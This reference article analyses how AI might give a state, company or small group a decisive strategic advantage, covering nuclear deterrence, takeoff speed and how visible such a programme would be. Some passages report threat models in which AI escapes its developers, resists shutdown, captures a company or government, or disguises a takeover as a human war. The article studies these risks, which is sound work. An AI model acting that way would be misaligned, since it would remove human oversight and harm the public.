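# Decisive strategic advantage from AI: how it could arise and whether others would see it coming

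## What a decisive strategic advantage is, and why time and visibility matter

A decisive strategic advantage is enough superiority for its holder to achieve complete world domination. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he asked whether the first project to build a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, would dictate the future for everyone else. The idea has since moved into national security policy. People who urge the United States to win a race for advanced AI often assume that the winner would gain such an advantage, and so do many people who think the race is a terrible idea.

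An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI and progress speeds up sharply as a result. It is the usual reason for thinking that a small lead could become an enormous one. Pimpale, who works on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, traces this idea to the statistician I. J. Good in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. In 1965, Good observed that a machine cleverer than people would also be better than people at designing still cleverer machines. For Pimpale, the nearest military precedent is the early Cold War, when only the United States had atomic bombs and the means to deliver them.

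Analysts disagree about whether AI could produce such an advantage at all, how long it would take to build, and how visible the work would be. Whether rivals, governments or the public could do anything about it depends on the last two. They would have time to respond to a weapon built in plain view over ten years, but not to one that a few people assembled in a month inside a datacentre.

### What counts as decisive

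*Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a chapter guide for an online reading group, gives Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". How much superiority that takes depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, points out that technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

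Bostrom linked a decisive strategic advantage to his earlier idea of a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defined as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. The concept is wider than world government. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. A singleton may result if someone uses a decisive strategic advantage, but Bostrom distinguished having that power from being willing to use it.

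Later writers have set the threshold in different places. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage by whether rivals' nuclear deterrents still work. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can project power widely and subdue its adversaries, but their nuclear deterrents remain intact. The paper's examples of what could provide this are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic electromagnetic pulse devices, and next-generation drones. A state with a "strategic monopoly" has also overturned the nuclear balance and can decide its rivals' fate. Technologies that could lead to such a monopoly include sensors that can locate submerged submarines, or a missile defence that stops any retaliatory strike.

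In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) discuss a "decisive military advantage", which concerns armed force between states, and set two conditions for it. First, superintelligence must bring an extremely rapid leap in military capability, because if improvement were gradual, other states could run their own projects and keep rough parity. Second, it must undermine existing deterrents, so that a nuclear power can no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) adopt a definition of decisive strategic advantage under which the holder can secure the outcomes it prefers "across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely. They add that the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptable level, and they think it far from clear that anyone could do this.

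Pimpale's own test is the most operational. An actor has the advantage if it has both the unilateral ability and the plausible political will to stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own, while it continues developing. He expects AI to advance over months or years, with several projects moving at once. An actor that can stop everyone else's progress during that time will eventually dominate, even if it could not do so at first. He includes political will because a weapon that its owner would never use, even in retaliation, gives little leverage. For example, a terrorist group might be willing to use a bioweapon that kills 99% of humanity and spares a chosen few who are immune, but a democracy would not. An actor could also gain the advantage without a war. An enforceable treaty that set up a joint AI project and punished defectors would give it to the project's collective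 leadership.

An example shows how much the wording of the definition matters. Suppose AI gives a state a cyberweapon that can shut down every rival's power grids and factories at once, while the rivals' missile submarines stay hidden at sea. Now suppose the state also learns to find the submarines and could destroy all its rivals' nuclear weapons before anyone fired them, though doing so would kill tens of millions of civilians. None of these writers discusses this exact case, so the verdicts below are inferences from their definitions.

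| Definition | Cyberweapon only | Cyberweapon plus the disarming strike |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's, as given by Grace | No, since rivals can still retaliate | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Subnuclear dominance | Strategic monopoly |
| Katzke and Futerman | No | Yes, if the leap came too fast for rivals to match |
| Patell and Guest | No | Only if the position lasts |
| Pimpale | No, for a state that fears retaliation | No for a democracy that would never do it, yes for a more ruthless holder |

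The definition also affects what a rival should look for. Pimpale notes that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium and bioweapons need a laboratory, but a cyberweapon needs only a computer. Subnuclear dominance could therefore emerge with very little for a rival to photograph, but a strategic monopoly probably needs many sensors or interceptors.

### Who might hold it

Most of the security literature focuses on states, usually the United States or China. States own the arsenals and armies that a strategic monopoly would draw on. In the United States, though, companies have the strongest drive and ability to build powerful AI. Patell and Guest think this mismatch matters less than it seems. The American government can buy what it needs, and has already made awards of up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for military uses of AI. Foreign governments may also treat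 a company as an arm of the state even when it isn't. Chinese military researchers did so in the case of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program.

Paul Christiano, who contributed a dissenting passage to Grace's guide, estimated that a team acting alone with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He called such a jump conceivable but unlikely. Larger budgets reduce the increase required, so by the same reasoning a project that spends a hundred billion dollars would need a hundredfold increase.

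A few people within a larger organisation could also hold a decisive strategic advantage. Following Bostrom, Grace distinguishes the number of people who work on a project from the number who control it. A very small group can control a project even when thousands work on it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a few people at a leading project might gain exclusive access to AI that is good at weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system powerful enough to defeat foreign militaries would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home.

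An AI system might hold the advantage itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion partly by whether a superintelligence's operators would keep control of it. Experts who expect them to keep control foresee dominance by the superintelligence's owners, while those who expect them to lose it foresee human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

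Each kind of holder leaves different signatures, the observable traces of a programme such as power use, construction, purchases or missing publications. A state that builds missile defences has to pour concrete and launch satellites, which foreign intelligence services are used to tracking. A company's datacentres are also visible, and its own government can usually inspect them. Bostrom, in Grace's summary, thought very large projects might be easy to monitor and small ones designed for secrecy from the outset hard to trace. But a small group inside a large project is perhaps the hardest case for an outside observer, because the group adds almost nothing to the project's visible traces. The evidence would be in access records and in who may instruct the model, where only colleagues or auditors could find it. An AI acting on its own behalf would present much the same problem.

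### Nuclear retaliation and the ways around it

Any actor that wants to dominate nuclear-armed states has to deal with their second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. When two powers both have this capability, a first strike by either "would be suicidal", deterrence analysts Winter-Levy and Lalwani said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. Strategists call the resulting standoff mutual assured destruction.

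Countries protect this capability by spreading their weapons across different kinds of forces. The United States has kept a "triad" of land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers since the early 1960s, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* describes how each kind of force operates. Missiles in hardened silos sit at known positions, but crews usually keep them ready to launch even in peacetime. Some countries also mount missiles on trucks, which normally stay in garrison and go out on patrol when the alert level rises. Submarines are by far the most likely to survive an attack because they are hard to find, but most navies keep only a fraction of theirs at sea at a time. Bombers can scatter quickly from their bases and, unlike missiles, can turn back if the crisis passes, as the Congressional Research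 Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) also notes.

A disarming first strike destroys or disables an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. It is a type of counterforce attack, which targets military forces, whereas a countervalue attack targets cities and industry. A decapitation strike targets leaders and their communications so that nobody is left who can order retaliation. Pimpale adds that an attacker could blunt the reply with missile defences or shelters, or might not care about its own people's lives, in which case no threat would deter it. Several countries guard against a disarming strike with a policy of launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before any have landed. This policy and hidden submarines reinforce each other, because an attacker that could track every submarine would still fail if the defender launched missiles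 from a few dozen silos in time.

Warning depends a good deal on whether a new weapon still works once others know about it. Open capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, still work and can be used to coerce rivals who know about them. Covert capabilities, such as Pimpale's example of a drone swarm that an AI company hides from its own government, work only while they stay secret. Researchers at the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies call such military assets "clandestine capabilities."

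Rivals who know about an open capability will work on countermeasures, but its owner may get what it wants by threat alone, and a spy cannot ruin the plan. A covert capability gives rivals less chance to prepare, but its owner must strike to gain anything from it, and a single leak may undo years of work. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long study this trade-off in peacetime military competition. They find that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they could potentially duplicate it and when they doubt that the adversary could counter it. The owner of an open capability thus needs secrecy, if at all, only until enough of it works, while a covert capability can still be thwarted if rivals discover it the day before it is used.

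### From a better AI to a usable threat

An AI lead is the time by which one actor's best AI systems are ahead of its nearest rival's. It is not in itself an advantage in power. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and nobody concludes from this that China must obey the United States. Grace argues that AI systems could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because different parties might control different copies. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reaching superintelligence a week before a rival would not automatically bring supremacy, because supremacy depends on the size of the gap in capabilities.

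Four more stages separate the lead from a threat that others must obey. The first is designing a weapon or system, where AI labour substitutes for human labour most directly because much of the work is software, calculation and drawings. The second is building and testing it, which needs factories, materials and experiments that cannot be rushed. AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that systems which excel in controlled environments often fail badly against an adversary, so this stage can force designers to start again. The third is fielding, which means making enough units, putting them in position, connecting them to existing forces and training the people who run them. Last, someone has to decide to use the capability or threaten to use it. That person must trust a system that has never faced a real opponent and accept the consequences if it falls short.

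Conversion time is how long it takes to turn an AI lead into a capability that is built, fielded and usable. It covers design, building and testing, and fielding. These stages can overlap, and their lengths depend heavily on the capability. Manufacturing takes up most of the time and money needed for a missile shield, but a cyberweapon requires almost none. For a disarming nuclear strike, Pimpale estimates two to five years from a sufficient AI lead. This is one analyst's judgement, from a qualitative study.

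### When detection comes in time

The bookkeeping that follows is this reference's own, though its ingredients are familiar from writing on arms races. Start the clock when an actor has an AI lead large enough to exploit and begins to convert it. Let C be the conversion time, D the time until a rival recognises what is happening, and R the time the rival then needs for an effective response. Detection helps only if

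D + R < C.

The warning time is C − D, the part of the conversion time that remains after recognition. The condition is therefore that the response time is shorter than the warning time.

Suppose C = 36 months, D = 12 and R = 18. The rival recognises the programme after 12 months, has 24 months of warning and finishes its response at month 30, with 6 months to spare. If AI speeds up the leader's work so that C falls to 15 months, the same rival has 3 months of warning and finishes 15 months too late. Better spying alone would not be enough, because an 18-month response to a 15-month programme would finish too late even if the rival recognised the programme immediately. These inputs are illustrative, but Pimpale's range for conversion time suggests how sensitive the result is. With D and R unchanged, the rival finishes 6 months late if conversion takes two years and 30 months early if it takes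 five.

The rival may have good AI of its own, which could cut R. If that AI speeds up the response by the same factor as AI sped up the leader's programme, R falls from 18 months to 7.5. A rival that recognises the programme at month 12 would then finish its response at month 19.5, still too late if C is 15. The delay before recognition has not shrunk, and it now takes up 12 of the 15 months available. The rival would have to recognise the programme within 7.5 months to respond in time.

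R also depends on the response. Sending more submarines to sea takes far less time than building new ones. Sabotaging the leader's AI project, the threat behind the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) proposal, might also be quick, but it has an earlier deadline. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, observes that interventions against the AI gap work only if the lagging side applies them early, because once the lead is large, the capable systems already exist. The time available for such responses therefore ends well before C.

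Recognition can also come too soon or be mistaken. Patell and Guest argue that rivals who merely perceive a severe threat may take extreme preventive action, even if the feared advantage is technically impossible. A preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage, could easily satisfy the inequality and still start a war over a capability the rival would never have gained.

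## The case that a lead of months could be decisive and hard to see

In arguing for an early winner, Bostrom compares the leading project's lead over its nearest rival with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. According to Grace's summary of his fifth chapter, the leader in the historical technology races he looked at was usually a few months to a few years ahead. If the takeoff lasts three weeks, a project with a six-month lead will have superintelligence long before any rival begins its own takeoff, but if the takeoff lasts twenty years, the runner-up will be close behind throughout.

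The cases in between are less obvious. Bostrom thought that a second project might begin its takeoff before the first had finished and still end up far behind, because each gain in capability speeds up the next. Suppose a system's capability doubles in six months, again in three, then in six weeks, and so on, and a rival follows the same path three months later. When the leader completes its sixth doubling, shortly before the end of the first year, it is 64 times as capable as when it began, while the rival is not quite 4 times as capable as its own starting level. The numbers are only illustrative, but with growth like this, a steady three-month lag can become a large gap in capability.

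Bostrom argued that even a rival who watched the leader closely could need months to switch to the leader's approach. One reader of Grace's guide objected that a government able to read the leader's code could simply run it. Another replied that the government might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, or might have the wrong hardware.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, brought the argument into the policy debate with his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he called it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" in a rapid intelligence explosion, because a few months might separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. Amadori and colleagues also cite a similar prediction from an Anthropic pitch deck, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too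 far ahead for anyone to catch up later.

Aschenbrenner's months refer to the AI lead, though, and not to the whole time needed to turn it into military superiority. He expected militaries without superintelligence to become hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years", and one of his examples was robot factories that turn out thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile, which would take time to build. He also did not want the outcome to stay hidden. He proposed that the United States offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win, which only works if China can see this too. So he claims that the race may be settled before the physical build-up has got very far, and he worried about last-ditch attempts at sabotage in the meantime.

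### Why it might not take a sudden jump

Much of the early debate assumed that one project would need an abrupt leap to gain a decisive lead. Christiano has long argued that takeoff would be more gradual. In a published conversation about his essay on takeoff speeds, he and Yudkowsky discuss his description of a fast takeoff, in which whoever builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across cognitive tasks, has a decisive strategic advantage. Christiano said the main disagreement was about what happens before superintelligence exists. If weaker systems have already transformed the economy by then, the first superintelligence arrives in a world full of powerful competitors.

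Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2019 that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) even without a sudden jump in AI progress. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo, 2021), he improved the argument and then described a serious flaw in it. He started from Christiano's forecast that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thought that a thirty-year technological lead during or after the Industrial Revolution would plausibly have been enough to take over the world. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent lead would be between about four months and three years. Technology projects quite often have leads of that length today, so a project that began the transition with one and kept it for a few years could gain a decisive advantage.

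At ten times the old pace, six months of progress is worth five years. That is well short of Kokotajlo's own threshold of thirty years, though it would be a formidable lead in most industries. To reach thirty years, a six-month lead would need progress to be sixty times faster, and the seven-month lead that Pimpale estimates America has over China would need it to be about fifty times faster. A lead of months can be worth years, but whether those years are enough depends on a speed-up that nobody has measured and on a historical judgement that is hard to check.

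Kokotajlo supported the judgement with a thought experiment in which the Germany of 1939 fights the whole world of 1910. A critic replied that Germany's tanks would soon have run out of fuel, and that the Europe of 1910 could not have supplied the fuel and steel they needed. Kokotajlo thought that Germany would have overrun western Europe first, or retooled within a year or two. Another critic pointed out that the thirty-year figure comes from large countries. An AI project that spends a billion dollars a year is roughly a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, so it would have to double about seventeen times to match everyone else. Kokotajlo answered that income is a poor guide to who can conquer whom, and cited the Spanish conquest of Mexico.

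### Christiano's objections

Christiano doubted that a project could keep its discoveries to itself and stay ahead. Selling access to technology brings in money to develop more of it, so a company that hoards its technology falls behind on computing power and everything else it has to buy. Kokotajlo replied that AI companies can go for years without a profit. DeepMind was then losing roughly a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept covering the losses.

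This reply works less well the faster the economy grows. If AI produces an enormous boom, the investors who can fund the leading project one year may be relatively poor a few years later. When another participant raised this, Kokotajlo agreed that a hoarder's lead would shrink along with its share of the world's money. He saw two ways around the problem. A company could sell AI services while keeping its methods secret, as Google does with its search engine. Or a government could tax the booming economy to fund a secret project, whose budget would then grow with the boom.

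They also disagreed about where progress comes from. Kokotajlo emphasised rare, talented people who talk face to face, and a single organisation can keep such people together and their ideas private. Christiano thought that computing power, energy, data and ordinary software mattered more. A project with more computing power than everyone else combined would already account for a large share of the world's spending, and he thought "coalition of states" would be a better name for it than "project". It would also be almost impossible to hide, so in Christiano's view others could see any project large enough to win.

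Kokotajlo expected the leader's rivals to struggle to unite against it. A coalition that included much of the world would leak, so the leader could keep using the coalition's discoveries while keeping its own secret. Christiano replied that the rivals would not need a special pact. Companies outside the leading project would share the benefits of their work through ordinary trade, as they do now, and the leader would have to pay for what it used like anyone else.

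The two ended up closer than they began. Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war handily, and that this would tend to take less time as progress accelerated. He doubted that a company could do the same, though he had allowed for one exception in his comments on Grace's guide. If some resource, such as the capacity to do AI research, suddenly became far more valuable than anyone had expected, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He thought this was unlikely, especially if people saw the change coming.

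### Do leads widen as progress speeds up?

In 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew a central part of his argument because of a mistake that he said none of his critics had caught. He had treated a lead measured in ideas as the same thing as a lead measured in time, but the two behave differently when progress accelerates.

He explained the difference with two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Two AI projects that kept all their discoveries private would behave the same way. The leader would accumulate more and more ideas that its rival lacked, but the rival would reach each milestone after the same delay. If only 10% of the leader's new ideas came from its own research, and the other 90% were public discoveries that both projects could use, most of the acceleration would be like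 a wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance between them would grow slightly, and the delay would shrink sharply.

A simple calculation, which is not Kokotajlo's, shows how much depends on secrecy. Let L be the leader's original lead in months, k the factor by which progress speeds up, and s the share of the leader's progress that stays private. Assume that public research speeds up for everybody at once, but that the follower's private research speeds up only when it reaches the level at which the leader's did. Until then the follower moves at k(1 − s) + s times the old pace, and it has L months' worth of old progress to make up. Its delay therefore becomes

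L / (k(1 − s) + s).

For a six-month lead and a tenfold speed-up, the results are as follows.

| Share of the leader's progress that stays private | Lead after the speed-up | What that lead is worth at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 months | 5 years |
| 90% | 3.2 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 1.1 months | 11 months |
| 10% | 20 days | 6.6 months |
| 0% | 18 days | 6 months |

Only the top row gives the five years in the original argument. A leader that keeps 90% of its progress private still loses almost half its lead in calendar time. If it keeps 50% private, which would be an extraordinary share for one organisation in a worldwide field, its lead is about a month.

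The relevant column depends on what the leader wants to build. For a weapon made only of software, almost everything depends on the quality of the AI, so the right-hand column is the better guide. If factories have to produce the weapon at roughly their usual pace, the leader has only the head start in the middle column, and a month is very little time for a manufacturing programme. One reader suggested to Kokotajlo that a decisive advantage might depend on the lead in ideas rather than clock time. He replied that it might, and called his own model "a bit janky".

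In the table's top row, the lead is six months both before and after the speed-up, although the gap in capability has grown tenfold. Estimates of how many months a rival is behind, such as Pimpale's, would not show this change. An outside observer would also need to know how fast the leader was moving and how much of its progress came from inside.

The private share could rise if AI took over the research. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which a system's own work becomes the main source of its improvement. Grace noted that before the crossover, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. After it, a leader whose AI systems do most of its research on its own computers might depend very little on public discoveries. Believers in AI dominance have this mechanism in mind. In their view, as Amadori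 and colleagues describe it, the first project to automate AI research would see any gap in capability grow at an accelerating rate. If chips or energy became the bottleneck, AI might help design and produce better chips.

However, if the follower can also automate completely six months later, the lead stays the same in calendar time. To lengthen it, the leader needs something that its rival will lack on reaching the same point. Kokotajlo listed several candidates. Large technology companies sometimes lobby for regulations that keep competitors out, a known leader attracts talent and investment, and a product with more users may bring in more data. He concluded that such factors would need to be very strong to overcome the automatic shrinkage. Yet he guessed that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough.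 On the calculation above, a 30% private share would cut a six-month lead to about 25 days, so his guess must depend on these other factors or on 25 days being enough.

Followers may also catch up faster than the car analogy implies. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites an argument by Brundage and Werner that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns. If each advance at the frontier takes more of both than the last, copying is easier than leading. Competitors can also "distil" a leading model by training their own on its answers. An intelligence explosion driven by better algorithms might escape these limits, because each system could find a more efficient way to train the next. But that depends on whether such discoveries also become harder to make, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat as a key open question.

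Theft could close the gap more quickly still. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level cybersecurity scale whose top level can withstand the best-resourced state attackers. They report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three and could not reach four or five within a few months. A state that stole the leader's model would catch up for the moment, if it had the skill to use and improve it. Kokotajlo counters that spying would not speed up as much as the research, because it depends partly on people, who take years to work their way into an organisation. A thief who needs several months to plan may steal a model that is already obsolete. This seems right about human spies, but less so about hackers, who would also have better AI.

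On balance, the case for widening leads is weaker than its proponents suggest. The leader's advantage in capability could well grow during an intelligence explosion, but it is much harder for the time competitors take to match each model to grow too, because many of the usual ways technology spreads would have to fail at once. The argument in the Anthropic pitch deck depends on that growing delay, since a competitor that is always six months behind matches any given model six months later.

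### The "wonder weapon" and how much of a gap it needs

A short lead matters most if it produces a weapon that requires almost no manufacturing. Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND raised this possibility with a United States Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony based on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd. The first of the five problems is that AGI might give its owner a first-mover advantage through the sudden emergence of a "decisive wonder weapon". Mitre's example was an AI so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's cyberdefences that it could carry out a first strike and completely disable any cyber retaliation. He asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced that its next model could do the work of a million top programmers on demand.

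A weapon like this fits the view well, because its conversion time could be very short and it would be a covert capability, useless once the enemy had repaired the weaknesses. But Mitre's example removes only the enemy's ability to respond in kind, so on its own it would bring no more than subnuclear dominance. Mitre also presented the wonder weapon only as a possibility and gave no probability for it. In discussing his second problem, however, he observed that military innovation has historically favoured those who adopt a technology well over those who invent it first.

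Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question how large a lead the wonder weapon would require. They number successive levels of AI capability CL-1, CL-2 and so on, and suggest that advocates of racing imagine some level at which AI can dominate anyone one level below. Progress may be more continuous, so that an actor at CL-30 might have a decisive advantage over one at CL-15 but not over one at CL-29, whose slightly weaker AI might be good enough for defence. In Mitre's example, a rival a few weeks behind could use its own AI to find and repair the same weaknesses.

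This objection is strong, but it depends on what the rival is doing with its AI at the time. A weaker system may miss some of the flaws that a stronger one finds, and an attacker might need only a few of them. Repairs also take time, particularly in power stations and military equipment that cannot easily be switched off. So a rival that has kept its best AI in the laboratory could be vulnerable to a competitor only slightly ahead, and would be much safer if it had already used that AI to strengthen its defences.

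It is also unclear what a successful strike would achieve. Mateusz, in an analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates the claim that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage from the claim that the United States could get one soon enough to justify the investment. He doubts the second claim, partly because nobody knows what conditions self-improving AI requires or where its limits lie. He also argues that being much more powerful is not enough to subjugate a country, citing the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. Those wars are good evidence that a stronger state may fail to govern a weaker one, but they are weaker evidence on Pimpale's narrower test, because stopping a rival's AI programme does not require governing the country.

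### Winning from inside one organisation

In the version of this view that gives outsiders the least to see, a company takes over a government without any war between states. When Christiano said that a company could not outgrow the world, Kokotajlo replied that he imagined a corporation taking over the United States government rather than fighting it. It would use lobbying and activism enhanced by AI, and "maybe some skullduggery". He argued that small groups have often gained control of much larger ones, so a company would not need to be nearly as strong as the state it captured. He usually also assumed that AI systems the company had built or bought would have taken over the company first.

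Mitre lists the related problem of "artificial entities". An AI with advanced programming skills might escape its developers' control, operate on its own across computer networks and resist attempts to switch it off. Bostrom expected that such a system, if it gained a decisive advantage, would be more likely than a human group to use it to form a singleton. Outsiders might also misread an AI takeover. In a comment on Grace's guide, Kokotajlo suggested that one could look like the outbreak of a world war between human factions, with the AI as strategic adviser to one of them.

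The lobbying that Kokotajlo imagined would be visible, but companies lobby all the time. Kokotajlo also expected the leading projects to "go quiet" at some point and keep their innovations to themselves, so outsiders could notice that publications and products had stopped appearing. That would be a real but ambiguous sign, because companies also keep trade secrets for ordinary commercial reasons. A company's finances might be more revealing. If Christiano is right about the cost of hoarding, a company that withholds its best systems from sale needs investors or a parent company to cover the lost income, and they will want to know why.

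Governments may be able to look inside AI projects and still not do so. Bostrom thought that states that anticipated an intelligence explosion would want to monitor or take control of the projects involved. But he also thought that the authorities might not notice what was happening, for instance if companies and academics resisted having their research seen as dangerous.

By 2021 Kokotajlo had come to think it was better to watch for points of no return than for decisive strategic advantage. After a point of no return, people can no longer change the outcome, even though nobody has yet taken over. If an AI system or a small group had gained effective control of a leading company, or of the officials who oversee it, such a point might pass well before there was any weapon to detect. A government that waited for evidence of a weapon would then be too late, however good its intelligence was.

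## The case that no AI lead cancels nuclear retaliation

A company that captured its own government, or a state that was years ahead of every rival, would still face other countries' nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon thinks those weapons would keep it from conquering the countries that have them, however good its AI became. He explains why in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers by AI and security specialists. He intends the argument to cover everything from today's language models to superintelligence, so it does not depend on AI progress slowing.

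Fearon begins with the strategist Thomas Schelling's observation that nuclear weapons changed international politics less because of their explosive power than because a state can use them on an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before nuclear weapons, a large population and an advanced economy produced a large army, which could conquer other countries. Now a country that can still destroy a few of an invader's cities is dangerous to invade, even if it would lose every battle.

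His example is North Korea, which has 7% of America's population, 2% of China's, and a minuscule economy. Before nuclear weapons, a country like that would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today North Korea can deter an invasion on its own, and America's thousands of extra warheads have not helped Washington stop the North Korean weapons programme. The example is imperfect because, as Fearon notes, North Korea could also do terrible damage to Seoul with conventional missiles. But the economic gap is already so wide that it is hard to see what more growth would change. In the interview Rodriguez recorded for the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025, Winter-Levy said the United States and South Korea together had a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea.

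Fearon compares conflicts between great powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side with more at stake may outbid a much stronger opponent. Kim Jong Un, for example, presumably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

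### What AI would have to provide

Fearon argues that AI could cancel nuclear retaliation only by giving its owner a reliable disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence. The attacker in such a strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons stores at almost the same time. This would take a vast amount of hardware and thousands of separate steps. AI might improve every step, but nobody could rehearse the whole operation against the real target. Nor could planners learn from repeated use, as engineers do with an air traffic system, because the strike would happen only once. Fearon therefore doubts that even a superintelligent planner could give a trustworthy estimate of its chances. He shows that no leader could be confident beforehand that the strike would succeed, but not that it would fail.

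Defenders can also make the task harder. If a commander picks a route by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligence cannot predict it, because it lacks the information it would need. Decoys give an attacker more objects to track. Networks with no outside connection are much harder to hack. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States could put its missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could put its own in Lake Baikal, an idea Fearon credits to his colleague Andrew Lim.

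Even a near-perfect missile shield would not rule out nuclear retaliation, because nuclear weapons can arrive by other means. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. Fearon adds that smugglers get huge volumes of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and that small nuclear devices might get in the same way.

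Of these countermeasures, decoys and random routes are cheap and fairly safe, but hiding bombs in a rival's cities could start a war if anyone found them, and the bombs would deter only a rival that suspected they were there. Fearon concedes that the measures states take to restore their deterrents may create new dangers. He also complains, with some justification, that debaters can always invent a threat nobody could answer if they may credit AI with any power that physics allows. But he can also keep inventing countermeasures, and each one takes time to put in place.

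### Is the search too hard for any computer?

Fearon draws on the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who goes further in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. An attacker must combine readings from many kinds of sensors into a single picture of where its targets are, a task known as sensor fusion. Geist argues that computers cannot be counted on to do this well enough for a disarming strike, no matter how powerful they become.

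Herbert Lin of Stanford University separates Geist's two reasons in a review, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025). The first is that some of the data will be wrong because of faulty sensors or enemy deception. To decide which readings to ignore, the attacker needs a theory of what is unreliable, and can't get one from more readings of the same doubtful quality. The second reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Many different arrangements of launchers and submarines could produce the same readings. Extra data rules some of them out, but it also increases the computation needed faster than anyone can add computing power, so the answer would come too late to help plan an attack.

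Lin points out that the intractability result holds only for the worst possible cases, and that the situations that arise in practice may be much easier to solve. Approximate answers can also take far less computation than exact ones. Winter-Levy mentioned Geist's claim in the 80,000 Hours interview and said he didn't know if he would go that far.

Both of Lin's qualifications are weaker for a disarming strike than for an ordinary battle. The defender can add decoys to push the problem towards the worst case. An approximate picture may be enough for a commander who can tolerate missing a few tanks, but not for one who must find every submarine. Complexity theory therefore gives good grounds for doubting any guarantee of success, though it doesn't show that a particular navy's submarines will stay hidden.

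Geist's argument about deception does not depend on the mathematics. *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, a review of his book in Insight Turkey, describes what he calls "fog-of-war machines", systems that confuse an opponent with forged images, false radar signals and physical objects built to fool AI classifiers. Geist thinks the techniques that might find a hidden submarine are also the best tools for keeping it hidden. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts this view with that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who worry that superintelligence could make a disarming strike possible for a time. Lin adds that defenders can test their tricks on their own forces, which they know better than any attacker does. Such testing would help less if the attacker's AI were far ahead, since a weaker system's forgeries might not fool a stronger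 one, though wooden decoys and camouflage netting depend less on the quality of the defender's AI.

### Where the defences are weakest

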